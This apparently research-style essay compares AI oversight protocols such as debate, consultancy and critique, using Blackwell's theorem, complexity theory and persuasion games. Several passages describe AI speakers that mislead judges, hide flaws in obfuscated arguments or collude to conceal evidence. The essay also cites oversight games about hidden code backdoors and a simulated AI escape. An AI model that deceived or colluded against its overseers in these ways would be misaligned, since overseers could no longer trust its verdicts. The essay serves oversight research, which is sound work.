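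An ideal judge never does worse for seeing a critique of the same answer, and the answers were the same in every pairing but Gemini's. By the point estimates, critique dominates the answer alone in every pairing except gpt-oss, where the judge accepted more wrong answers after reading the critique (46% against 40%). But five pairings are too few for a general rule, according to the paper. The two conditions, a good critic and a judge that checks, also failed in the same two pairings, so the data can't show whether a good critic would help a judge that doesn't check, or whether a judge that checks would gain anything from a mediocre critic.

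### What single scores keep and discard

The Opus judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones after consultancy, compared with 65% and 40% when it read the answer alone. The consultant's speeches made the judge's acceptances less trustworthy and its rejections more trustworthy. Neither verdict therefore dominates the other, and which one ranks higher can depend on the choice of score.

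The judge has higher accuracy with the consultant than without, 69.7% to 63.0%, because accuracy counts accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one as equally bad. About 39% of the answers in this experiment were wrong. At that rate, a user should prefer the judge without the consultant if they lose more than about 1.6 times as much from accepting a wrong answer as they gain from accepting a correct one.

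**Macro-F1** narrowly reverses the order, with 0.615 for consultancy and 0.621 for the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues chose it because it gives the rarer class more influence than accuracy does, so a judge that approves everything can no longer score well just because most answers are correct. But it still depends on the share of wrong answers, and it can give different scores to equally useless verdicts. If half the answers are wrong, a judge who tosses a coin scores 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. This could have favored debate in the comparison, since consultancy makes judges more likely to accept answers. It does not explain the main results, because the average of the true acceptance and true rejection rates, which is 50% for any judge who ignores the evidence, also rises by 13 to 14 points in the three pairings where debate helped.

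**Agent score difference**, from Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, asks what a model gains by arguing for the truth. Let *p*_T be the probability that the judge gives to the model's answer when the model argues for the true answer, and *p*_F the probability when it argues for the false one. The score is

log *p*_T − log *p*_F.

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. It is zero when the judge believes whatever the model says, so OpenTrust, the protocol that had very high accuracy without any oversight, correctly scores zero.

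The experiments use squared errors instead of logarithms to avoid infinite values, and that version simplifies to 2 × (*p*_T − *p*_F). For a judge who only accepts or rejects, its average is twice the gap between the true and false acceptance rates. The two versions can rank protocols differently because the squared version depends only on the difference between the two rates and the logarithmic version only on their ratio. If a judge reported the acceptance rates of protocols A and C as probabilities, A would score higher on the squared version (1.2 against 1.1) and C would score higher on the logarithmic version (2.5 against 1.1).

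In a small trial on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 on the squared version. An unaided judge scored 1.24, a single one-sided argument 1.23, and consultancy with questions from the judge only 0.28 to 0.37. Consultancy did far worse than the one-sided argument, although asking questions would not have hurt an ideal judge. This suggests that the questions gave the consultant more chances to mislead this judge.

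**Elo ratings** come from chess. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a Guard and a stronger opponent, the Houdini. They fit a rating for each model in each role, so that the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent should win one game in eleven. Relating these ratings to the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena ratings, shows how oversight changes as the two sides become more capable, which the other scores leave out. But the ratings don't distinguish between kinds of mistake. In the backdoor game, for example, a model hides a fault in a program and the Guard inspects it. The Guard's success on sabotaged programs doesn't measure how often it would flag clean ones.

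The resulting numbers are also hard to compare between games. When the model to be overseen is 400 points stronger in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimate success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for a simulated AI escape. These estimates allow for several steps, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. Engels and colleagues point out that a debate judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. The estimate for debate, though the highest, is therefore less than two percentage points better than guessing.

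### Does any protocol win across judges and tasks?

No measured result so far shows that one oversight protocol is more informative than another in Blackwell's sense. The most consistent result is that debate beats consultancy when the consultant has to defend a randomly chosen side. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found this on all nine of their tasks, with 128 questions each and Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and consultant. This comparison is less demanding than it sounds because, in half the cases, the judge in consultancy hears only the wrong side.

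Against a judge who simply answers the question, the order depended on the judge. On text questions where the debaters had no extra information, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate, and did the same to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as strong as the debaters. (Debate did better when the debaters could quote a passage hidden from the judge.)

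Kenton and colleagues also compared the protocols when the model chose its own side. After consultancy, judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong choices. Debate made them much better at catching wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Debate could still dominate consultancy. If a judge accepts right and wrong choices at exactly the same rate under one protocol, the verdict carries no information, and any other protocol dominates that one, however many right choices its judge rejects.

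Debate can do worse than other ways of using two models. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two strong models answer expert-level multiple-choice questions and kept 620 questions on which exactly one of them was right. In debate, each model defended its answer for up to five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the source of their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. Judges were right 49.2% of the time after debate, 57.0% after reading arguments the two models wrote independently, and 62.1% after disagreement resolution.

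On average, the debates were no better than a coin toss between the two models' answers, which would have been right half the time. Always choosing the answer of the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, more often than any of the protocols, but an overseer would have to know which model was stronger. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models and datasets. But on the hardest dataset, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the consultants, it was about 19 points worse than two independent arguments.

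The judges contributed little to the protocol's success. When the models agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the models essentially decided the verdict. This works as long as the models are honest, which Jiang and colleagues assume. With stronger judges the order reversed, and debate led by about 3 to 4 points. An overseer who changes the judge might therefore need to change the protocol too.

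Debate's advantage over consultancy is clearer with human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Carro and colleagues found that accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not change significantly with consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). How much people gain also depends on what they believed beforehand.

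Under some assumptions, the COVID-19 figures are enough to test for dominance. If people were equally accurate on true and false claims after debate, a debate verdict multiplies or divides the odds that a claim is true by 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. In consultancy, where the consultant is right half the time, 60% accuracy means that people agreed with a correct consultant 20 points more often than with a wrong one. Debate therefore dominates if people agreed with the consultant in between 25% and 75% of the sessions. Outside that range, the rarer response, whether agreement or disagreement, would be stronger evidence than a debate verdict.

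A different consultant could also change the result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Khan and colleagues that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. A protocol's lead over consultancy may therefore grow with a stronger model simply because consultancy gets worse.

There is less evidence about people who read critiques. Elasky and colleagues cite two studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and code (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). The critiques also reported some flaws that didn't exist. Finding more real flaws lowers the false acceptance rate, but invented ones can also lower the true acceptance rate, so a count of flaws found can't show that one protocol dominates another.

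*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a newer, very small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped the four see the paper's real quality, or it may have drawn them all to the same few points. The ratings can't show which happened, because nobody knows the right score for the paper.

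## Can debate inform a judge who already has all the evidence?

Whether the booking function is correct follows from its dozen lines of code and the user's request, so a judge who has both already has all the evidence. A critic who points out that the function loses the 9 am booking adds only something the judge could have worked out. Most questions in mathematics are like this too.

Critique and debate are worthless to an ideal Bayesian judge who already has all the evidence. Let *X* be everything the judge sees without a critic, and *Y* the critique. If the critic also works only from *X*, then anyone who has *X* could generate *Y*, drawing at random wherever the critic's wording is random. *X* alone can therefore simulate *X* and *Y* together, and *X* can be recovered from the pair by deleting *Y*. Each experiment is at least as informative as the other, so Blackwell's order ranks them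 as equal, and every protocol that shows the judge the code and the request ties for first place.

Philosophers call the assumption behind this result *logical omniscience*. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, define it as knowing every tautology and every logical consequence of what one knows. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, first published in 1967), Hacking gives the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The theory of personal probability requires that person to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. *Logical Induction* (2016) traces the complaint back at least to Good in 1950.

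Debaters can do computation for a real judge by carrying out a search and presenting a result that is quick to check. This help has no value under Blackwell's theorem, which assumes that the judge can do unlimited computation.

### How does complexity theory measure the help?

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The debaters have unlimited computing power. What the judge can settle then depends on how many statements the debaters make:

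| What the judge hears | The answer is "yes" if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The judge's own calculation gives "yes" | P |
| One argument | Some argument makes the judge accept | NP |
| An argument and a reply | Some argument makes the judge accept, whatever the reply | Σ₂P |
| A long exchange | The side arguing for "yes" can always force a win | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In the last row, the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question.

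One of their examples is counting prime numbers, which we can shrink to a game about the numbers from 0 to 15. There are six primes in this range (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims there are seven. She must split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong. They repeat this with that half until one number is left.

| Alice's claim | How Alice splits it | What Bob disputes |
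|---|---|---|
| 7 primes in 0–15 | 4 in 0–7 and 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 3 primes in 8–15 | 1 in 8–11 and 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 2 primes in 12–15 | 1 in 12–13 and 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 1 prime in 14–15 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge checks that each split adds up and that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. A false total has at least one false part, so Bob always has something to dispute. If Alice had said six and split it truthfully, Bob would have had no false part to dispute. For the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, the game takes 100 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number for primality.

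The judge may not even need to read most of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit of *s* simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number (log₂ *s* bits), its claimed output and its two inputs, so

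bits read ≤ log₂ *s* + 3.

For a million gates, that is about 23 bits. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge has to read at least log₂ *n* bits, so the bound can't be improved much. Their main theorem is that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE that allows extra advice for each length of question. The bound counts only what the judge reads, and Alice still has to write out a million values.

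A second speaker isn't always necessary. By the classic theorem IP = PSPACE, a judge who asks one untrusted speaker random questions can also settle any problem in PSPACE. But the method needs a formal description of the whole problem, including the judge's part in it, and nobody has one for human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends single-speaker methods to some computations that consult an outside source of answers, which could be a person.

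### What if the debaters cannot find the flaw either?

In the prime game, Bob always knew which half was false. Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one can exploit them.

Suppose Alice claims that a certain number is prime, and the number is too large for Bob to factor. A quick test shows Bob that it is not prime, without revealing a factor. Alice then splits her claim into two parts, that the number has no factor below some value *X* and that it has none between *X* and its square root. Bob knows that at least one of these is false, but he can't always tell which, because if he could do so for every *X*, he could find a factor by repeatedly halving the search range. When he can't tell, he looks to the judge like a debater with no valid objection.

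This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, credit Barnes with describing it in 2020, after it arose naturally in experiments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives an earlier protocol that avoids the problem and needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the computation is. The honest debater also doesn't have to do much more work than the task itself takes. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument. For a large code change, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

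In **prover-estimator debate**, Alice (the prover) breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob (the estimator) gives each one a probability. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Bob no longer has to find the flaw in her argument. If Alice has hidden it so well that she can't find it either, she can't show that his low probabilities are wrong, and she loses.

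But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by giving low probabilities to many subclaims. Alice is sure to win with a true claim only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion much. (The 2026 version of the paper corrects the definition of stability, after an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.) For code, Alice might need to supply many tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. Bob's guarantee against false claims doesn't require stability, but it holds only on average over questions, and his winning strategy depends on Alice's. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it.

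Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a protocol with stronger guarantees. Alice states whether each subclaim is true. Bob can then either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round. Their example is a claim that holds if most papers in a field support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones she has misdescribed, so when Bob picks at random from her two thirds, his chance of hitting one is at least

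(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

If she had said that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single misdescribed paper could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Bob objects if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, after *d* levels of subclaims, one run of the debate catches a false claim with probability at least

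ρ^(−*d*).

With ρ = 4 and three levels, one run has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so 191 runs, with one human judgement each, catch it at least 95% of the time. If every claim has 99 subclaims, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that when the best available argument has ρ = 4 at each of the three levels, any method that can only put questions to a human needs at least 58 judgements to be right 95% of the time.

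Honesty is now a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning it works whatever the other does. Bob can follow his sampling rule without guessing Alice's strategy, and the guarantee covers each question separately.

But the protocol saves little on a chain of reasoning in which every step has to be right. For 99 such steps, ρ is 99, and the protocol needs about as many runs as there are claims. Mathematical proofs often have this form, and one wrong line can break a program. In such cases the judge still depends on a debater who can find the mistake.

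### Why is this not an order of experiments?

The complexity results rank protocols by which questions a limited judge could settle if everyone played perfectly. Without help, the judge can settle problems in P; with one argument, problems in NP; and with a full debate, problems in PSPACE. Each class contains the ones before it.

Blackwell's order compares tables of probabilities, which these results don't provide. If a protocol can settle a question under optimal play, its true acceptance rate is 100% and its false acceptance rate is 0%, so any two protocols that can settle the question are tied. If a question lies outside a protocol's class, we can't derive the protocol's error rates from the theory, and its verdicts might still be right 99% of the time. The classes also describe how effort grows as questions get longer, so they are of little use for judging one function of a dozen lines.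 A developer could accept every theorem above and still find that consultancy gives better verdicts than debate in practice.

Optimal play is also a strong assumption, because debaters may be unable to learn a winning strategy even when one exists. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) show this in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* by constructing cases in which competing debaters can't learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

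### Can Blackwell's theorem allow for the cost of thinking?

There are at least three ways to repair the comparison, and each keeps a different part of the theorem.

A developer can **compare the verdicts of one fixed judge**, as in the earlier comparison of debate and consultancy. The person who acts on the verdict doesn't analyse the code, so the verdict can be informative to that person even though the code already determines the answer. Blackwell's theorem still holds in full, because using an accept-or-reject verdict takes almost no thought. However, the developer no longer gets a general ranking of transcripts, because each new judge requires a new table.

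We can restrict Blackwell's comparison to decision rules and garblings that are quick to compute. Suppose that someone with P's signal can imitate Q's signal in at most *c* minutes. Any rule that takes *t* minutes with Q then takes at most *t* + *c* minutes with P. So P is still at least as useful as Q if the user of P gets the extra *c* minutes. A judge with exactly ten minutes needs that extra time, but a user limited to polynomial time doesn't, because one polynomial-time step followed by another still takes polynomial time.

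The converse also holds under mild conditions. The original proof showed that if no garbling of P reproduces Q, some set of payoffs makes Q the better choice. The same construction works for garblings that are easy to compute, provided the user can choose between them at random, because in that decision the user of Q just does what the signal recommends. The construction needs only one action for each of Q's signals. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) likewise states that, for users without limits, checking decisions with two actions is enough to determine whether P dominates an accept-or-reject verdict, however many states there are.

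This version breaks the tie. Suppose the judge receives the critique encrypted with a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages. For an ideal Bayesian, the encrypted and plain critiques are equally good. For a real judge, the plain one dominates, because decrypting a critique without the private key takes far more computation than encrypting it. Similarly, deleting a critique from a transcript is easy, but writing a good one from the code alone may be very hard, so the code with the critique can be strictly better than the code alone. This version is difficult to use in practice because nobody has a list of the rules a particular person or model can apply in ten minutes.

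*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) measures usable information relative to a *predictive family* V, the set of rules that a user can apply. Each rule turns what the user sees into probabilities for the thing to be predicted. A rule that gives probability *p* to the truth has a log loss of −log₂ *p*, and *H*_V is the lowest average log loss that any rule in V can achieve. Usable information is the amount by which seeing the evidence lowers *H*_V.

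*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) extends the definition to a user who already has some other information. In our case that is the code, which gives

usable information in the transcript = *H*_V(correctness | code) − *H*_V(correctness | code and transcript).

We can try this on the invented critique table from the beginning, with half the functions wrong:

| What the reader can do | Usable information in the code | Added by the critique |
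|---|---|---|
| Neither analyse code nor follow a critique | 0 | 0 |
| Follow a critique but not analyse code | 0 | 0.25 bits |
| Anything, with no limit | 1 bit | 0 |

A critique is therefore most useful to a reader in the middle. Ordinary mutual information, which corresponds to the last row, gives a critique no value for any reader.

In ordinary information theory, processing a signal can never make it more informative. Processing can increase usable information, however, because a limited user may get more from a message once it is decrypted, or from code once someone has traced what it does. Debate relies on this to help a judge who already has all the evidence. Some processing still cannot increase usable information. If garbling the evidence and then applying any rule in the family is always equivalent to applying another rule in the family, that garbling cannot help. Usable information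 is never negative on average, because the definition of a predictive family lets the user ignore the evidence. It can be negative for a single case, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, when the model would have predicted that case better without the input.

Like mutual information, usable information is a single number, so a higher value doesn't show that a protocol is better for every decision. It also describes the best rule in the family, which may not be the rule used by the judge who reads the debates. A developer would estimate it without the judge, by training one predictor on the code and another on the code with the transcript, then comparing their losses on new examples.

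*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor, *epiplexity*, which measures how much learnable structure an observer with limited time can extract from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer. Computation can increase epiplexity, and so can reordering the data, which suggests that the order of speeches in a debate could matter too. But epiplexity is further from what an overseer needs, because it doesn't depend on any particular task. A transcript could be full of learnable structure that has nothing to do with whether the function works.

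### What happened when researchers hid the evidence?

In the early experiments where debate clearly helped, the debaters had information that the judge couldn't see. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories of roughly 6,000 tokens. The debaters had read the story, but the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations that the software had checked against the text. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of questions with language models as debaters. Each question had one right and one wrong answer.

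| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

(Michael and colleagues did not test judges without help, but in 91% of their debates the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55%.)

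Even an ideal Bayesian would gain from these debates. Nobody can deduce what happens in an unread story, so a checked quotation is new evidence. In the study by Khan and colleagues, a model judge with the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so the other model judges were mainly missing the text. Debate can't help if the debaters can't show the evidence. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden.

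With human speakers, Michael and colleagues found that debates revealed less of the story than consultancies, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%, so the amount of evidence doesn't explain why debate beat consultancy. Debate probably helped partly because of which passages the judges saw. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent could quote it. The opponent could also explain what a passage meant, and the accuracy figures don't separate these two kinds of help.

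When judges could see everything, the gains were smaller and less consistent. Kenton and colleagues found that debate's effect on these questions depended on the judge, and Elasky and colleagues found a clear gain over consultancy in three of five pairings. These gains are more relevant to the difficulty raised at the start of this section because the judge already had the whole problem and the answer. Carro and colleagues agree that a hidden passage is too narrow a test, and argue that the gap between debaters and judge should come from several abilities at once.

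A single debate can supply both evidence and reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a debate about a code change in which the critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The code's author replies by tracing the function step by step. The critic then disputes one call to a library, the author cites the library's documentation, and the critic objects that the production system runs a different version. Given enough time, the judge could have traced the function alone, but could not have learned by reasoning which version the production system runs.

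An experiment could measure the two separately by giving similar judges different parts of the material:

| Comparison | What a gain in accuracy would measure |
|---|---|
| Question alone, then with the debaters' quotations | Evidence |
| Quotations alone, then the whole debate | Mostly help in interpreting the quotations |
| Whole story, then the story with the debate | Help with reasoning, since the judge already has the text |

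The last comparison is the most similar to checking code. It requires questions that judges often get wrong even with the full text, because a judge who is right 92.5% of the time after reading the story can gain at most 7.5 percentage points from a debate.

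## What changes when the speakers choose what the judge sees?

Blackwell's theorem assumes a fixed table of signal probabilities. In consultancy and debate, the table depends on speakers who gain or lose from the verdict, and who may argue differently for a lenient judge than for a strict one. The protocol only sets the rules of a game, such as who speaks and what they may show. To find the experiment a protocol produces, we need the game's equilibrium, in which no speaker can do better by changing only their own strategy.

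### A consultant who chooses the evidence

The simplest such game has one speaker. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses which investigations to carry out but must report the results honestly.

We can retell the example with code. Suppose that 30% of a model's functions are correct, and that the judge accepts a function when it is at least 50% likely to be correct. A consultant picks the test suite and gains whenever the judge accepts. The judge is an ideal Bayesian who knows what the consultant wants, how the suite behaves and whether the function passed.

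The judge rejects every function if the test suite is useless and accepts 30% of them if it is perfect. The consultant does best with a suite that passes every correct function and 3/7 of the wrong ones, perhaps by including very few unsorted lists. Out of 100 functions, 30 correct and 30 wrong ones pass. A function that passes therefore has exactly a 50% chance of being correct, which is just enough for the judge to accept it, so the judge accepts all 60.

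The judge is right about the 30 correct functions and the 40 wrong ones that fail the tests, which is 70% of the total. It would also be right 70% of the time if it rejected every function without looking at the tests.

A graph of the chance of acceptance against the judge's belief shows why the consultant can't do better. The chance is 0 for beliefs below 50% and 1 for beliefs of 50% or more. The judge's beliefs after the tests have to average 30%, so if the tests lead to one of two beliefs, the overall chance of acceptance is the height at 30% of the straight line between those two points on the graph. The best line runs from a belief of 0 (never accept) to a belief of 50% (always accept), and its height at 30% is 0.6.

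For a prior *p* and a judge who accepts at a higher belief *t*, the same reasoning gives a false acceptance rate of

*f* = *p*(1 − *t*) / ((1 − *p*)*t*).

With *p* = 0.3, this gives:

| Belief the judge requires | Wrong functions that pass | Functions accepted | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 75% | 55% |
| 50% | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| 75% | 14% | 40% | 90% |
| 90% | 5% | 33% | 97% |

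Every correct function passes in each row, so each experiment dominates the ones above it. But if the required belief reflects the judge's real stakes, none of these judges gains anything, because they are indifferent between accepting and rejecting after a pass. A judge who would accept without evidence also gains nothing, because the consultant then reveals nothing. So this kind of consultancy doesn't help the judge with any accept-or-reject decision, as long as the consultant knows the judge's stakes.

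The tables can still be useful to someone with different stakes. Suppose another user gains 1 from accepting a correct function and loses 2/3 from accepting a wrong one, and so accepts when the function is at least 40% likely to be correct. This user gains 0.1 from tests aimed at the 50% judge, but nothing from tests aimed at this user. Acceptance rates measured with one judge may therefore not apply to a judge with different stakes.

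A judge can also gain by being stricter than the stakes require. If the judge who accepts at 50% could commit in advance to accepting only at 75%, the consultant would have to choose a better suite, and 90% of the verdicts would be right. The commitment has to be firm, because a judge who was 60% confident would be tempted to accept.

### Why an opponent brings everything out

If the consultant faces an opponent who gains whenever the judge rejects and can also run any test, including further tests on functions that passed the consultant's suite, the only equilibrium is full revelation, as Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) show in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*.

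Suppose the evidence leaves the judge with a belief *b* strictly between 0 and 1. If *b* is at least 50%, the judge accepts. The opponent then has a reason to run a decisive test, because the judge would reject with probability 1 − *b* after seeing the result. If *b* is below 50%, the judge rejects, and the consultant has a reason to run the same test, because it would lead to acceptance with probability *b*. So one of them always has a reason to reveal more until the judge is certain.

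In the example, the opponent would expose the 30 wrong functions that pass the consultant's suite. The judge would then accept only the 30 correct ones and always be right, compared with 70% of the time when either speaker is alone. An opponent alone would have revealed nothing, since the judge rejects by default.

This result doesn't depend on the prior or the judge's stakes. Under these assumptions, debate has a true acceptance rate of 100% and a false acceptance rate of 0%, so it dominates consultancy and every other protocol.

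The result requires the speakers to have opposed interests. With any two speakers, full revelation is one equilibrium, even if both would rather hide everything, because neither can take back what the other has revealed. But speakers with the same interests would probably settle on a different equilibrium.

Even partly shared interests can keep the judge from learning everything. In another example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, a terrorist is on trial, and it is unclear whether interrogators obtained the confession legally or through torture. The attorneys want opposite verdicts, but neither wants terrorist groups to learn about interrogation methods. If this shared concern has a weight of 16 and winning the case has a weight of 1, the judge's belief can stay at 25% or 75% in equilibrium. With a prior of 30%, the judge is right only 75% of the time in the least informative equilibrium. Two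 debaters built from the same model might likewise both want to hide something, even if each wants to win.

### When can competition reduce information?

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, give an example with two drug companies. Each drug works well for a given patient with probability 20%. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if the chance that it works well is above 50%. Each company can reveal which patients its own drug suits, or reveal nothing. The market shares are:

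| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever its rival does. If they cooperated, both would reveal information, and customers would be better informed. This happens because neither company can reveal anything about the other's drug. If each could, it would want to, and full revelation would be an equilibrium. A developer who asks two models to submit rival functions should let each model test the other's function.

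The general condition is that the set of available evidence is *Blackwell-connected*. This means that, whatever the others reveal, each speaker can single-handedly bring about any more informative outcome that the speakers could reach together. When this holds, cooperating speakers never reveal strictly more, in Blackwell's sense, than competing ones do in equilibrium. When it fails, some preferences make competition reduce information, as in the drug example. (The result assumes that speakers don't randomise between strategies and that there is a single best outcome for them as a group.)

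This condition is demanding, because each speaker must be able to tailor evidence to whatever the others reveal. Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, show that a weaker condition is enough when the speakers are directly opposed. In their model, the speakers run independent experiments at the same time, so neither can respond to the other's results. With two states, every equilibrium still reveals the truth unless the speakers are indifferent to what the judge learns. This is because a speaker can always run an experiment that occasionally gives near-conclusive evidence, strong enough to outweigh any inconclusive result from the other side. With more states, a single judge choosing from a finite list of actions typically learns enough to choose the best one. If the speakers are only nearly opposed, the equilibria come close to full revelation.

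But two directly opposed speakers can be less informative than either one alone if they have few experiments to choose from. In another of Ravindran and Cui's examples, which uses artificial payoffs, the prior is 50%, one speaker gains only when the judge's belief is exactly 25% or 75%, and the other gains only at 26% or 74%. Each has one experiment that produces the beliefs it wants and another that reveals almost nothing. Either speaker alone would use the first, and the judge would be right about three quarters of the time. When both speak, each uses the second to stop the other from gaining, and the judge is right only 51% of the time.

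Competition can lead to an outcome that Blackwell's order can't compare with the cooperative one. Suppose, adapting an example from the 2016 paper by Gentzkow and Kamenica, that a judge cares a great deal about whether a function works and very slightly about which of two style conventions it follows. Two speakers with identical interests want the judge to be right about whether the function works but undecided about its style. If both reveal the style, neither can undo this alone, and neither gains by adding anything about whether the function works, so this is an equilibrium. Blackwell's order can't rank it against the cooperative outcome, in which the speakers reveal only whether the function works, because each outcome gives the judge information the other doesn't. But the judge's payoff is 0.51 in the equilibrium and about 1.01 if the speakers cooperate.

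Hearing from fewer speakers can also help, because it can change what they choose to reveal. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes a policymaker deciding on a policy that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each of two experts shares the policymaker's aims with a small probability, say 10%, and otherwise always wants the policy to go ahead. If the policymaker hears both, there is an equilibrium in which the biased experts always recommend the policy, and the policymaker is right only 59.5% of the time.

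Now suppose the experts must commit to a way of reporting before the policymaker chooses which one to hear. Each wants to be chosen because the other may have different aims, so each tries to offer slightly more information than the other, until the policymaker always learns enough to decide correctly. If both experts were certain to be biased, neither would mind losing to the other, and the effect would disappear. A developer could try something similar by publishing how informative each consultant has been and letting the judge pick one.

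### Do AI debaters meet the conditions?

These models assume that speakers **commit** to how they will produce evidence before they see the results. An AI with fixed weights comes fairly close to this, because its weights determine how it will argue about each kind of answer. But the judge also needs to know how the AI argues, for example by studying many past transcripts with known answers. Any further training makes those transcripts out of date.

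A developer can enforce part of the commitment by logging every test a speaker runs, so that the speaker can't run ten tests and show only the one that passed. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to similar rules elsewhere. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers who want to publish in a major journal must register a trial before they enrol anyone.

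Speakers in the basic models also don't know the answer when they choose their evidence. A debater that has already noticed the lost 9 am booking can avoid testing unsorted lists, and that choice gives the judge a clue. Ravindran and Cui extend their result to speakers with some private information, but not to speakers who may already be certain of the answer.

**Equal access to evidence** is harder to arrange. Suppose the consultant can prove nothing, and the opponent can find a failing input for 60% of wrong functions. When the opponent finds none, the judge's belief that the function is correct rises from 30% to about 52%, so the judge accepts it. The verdicts are right 72% of the time, compared with 70% if the judge rejected everything. If the opponent could expose fewer than 4/7 of the wrong functions (about 57%), the judge would reject even the functions that survived, so the debate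 would not help this judge.

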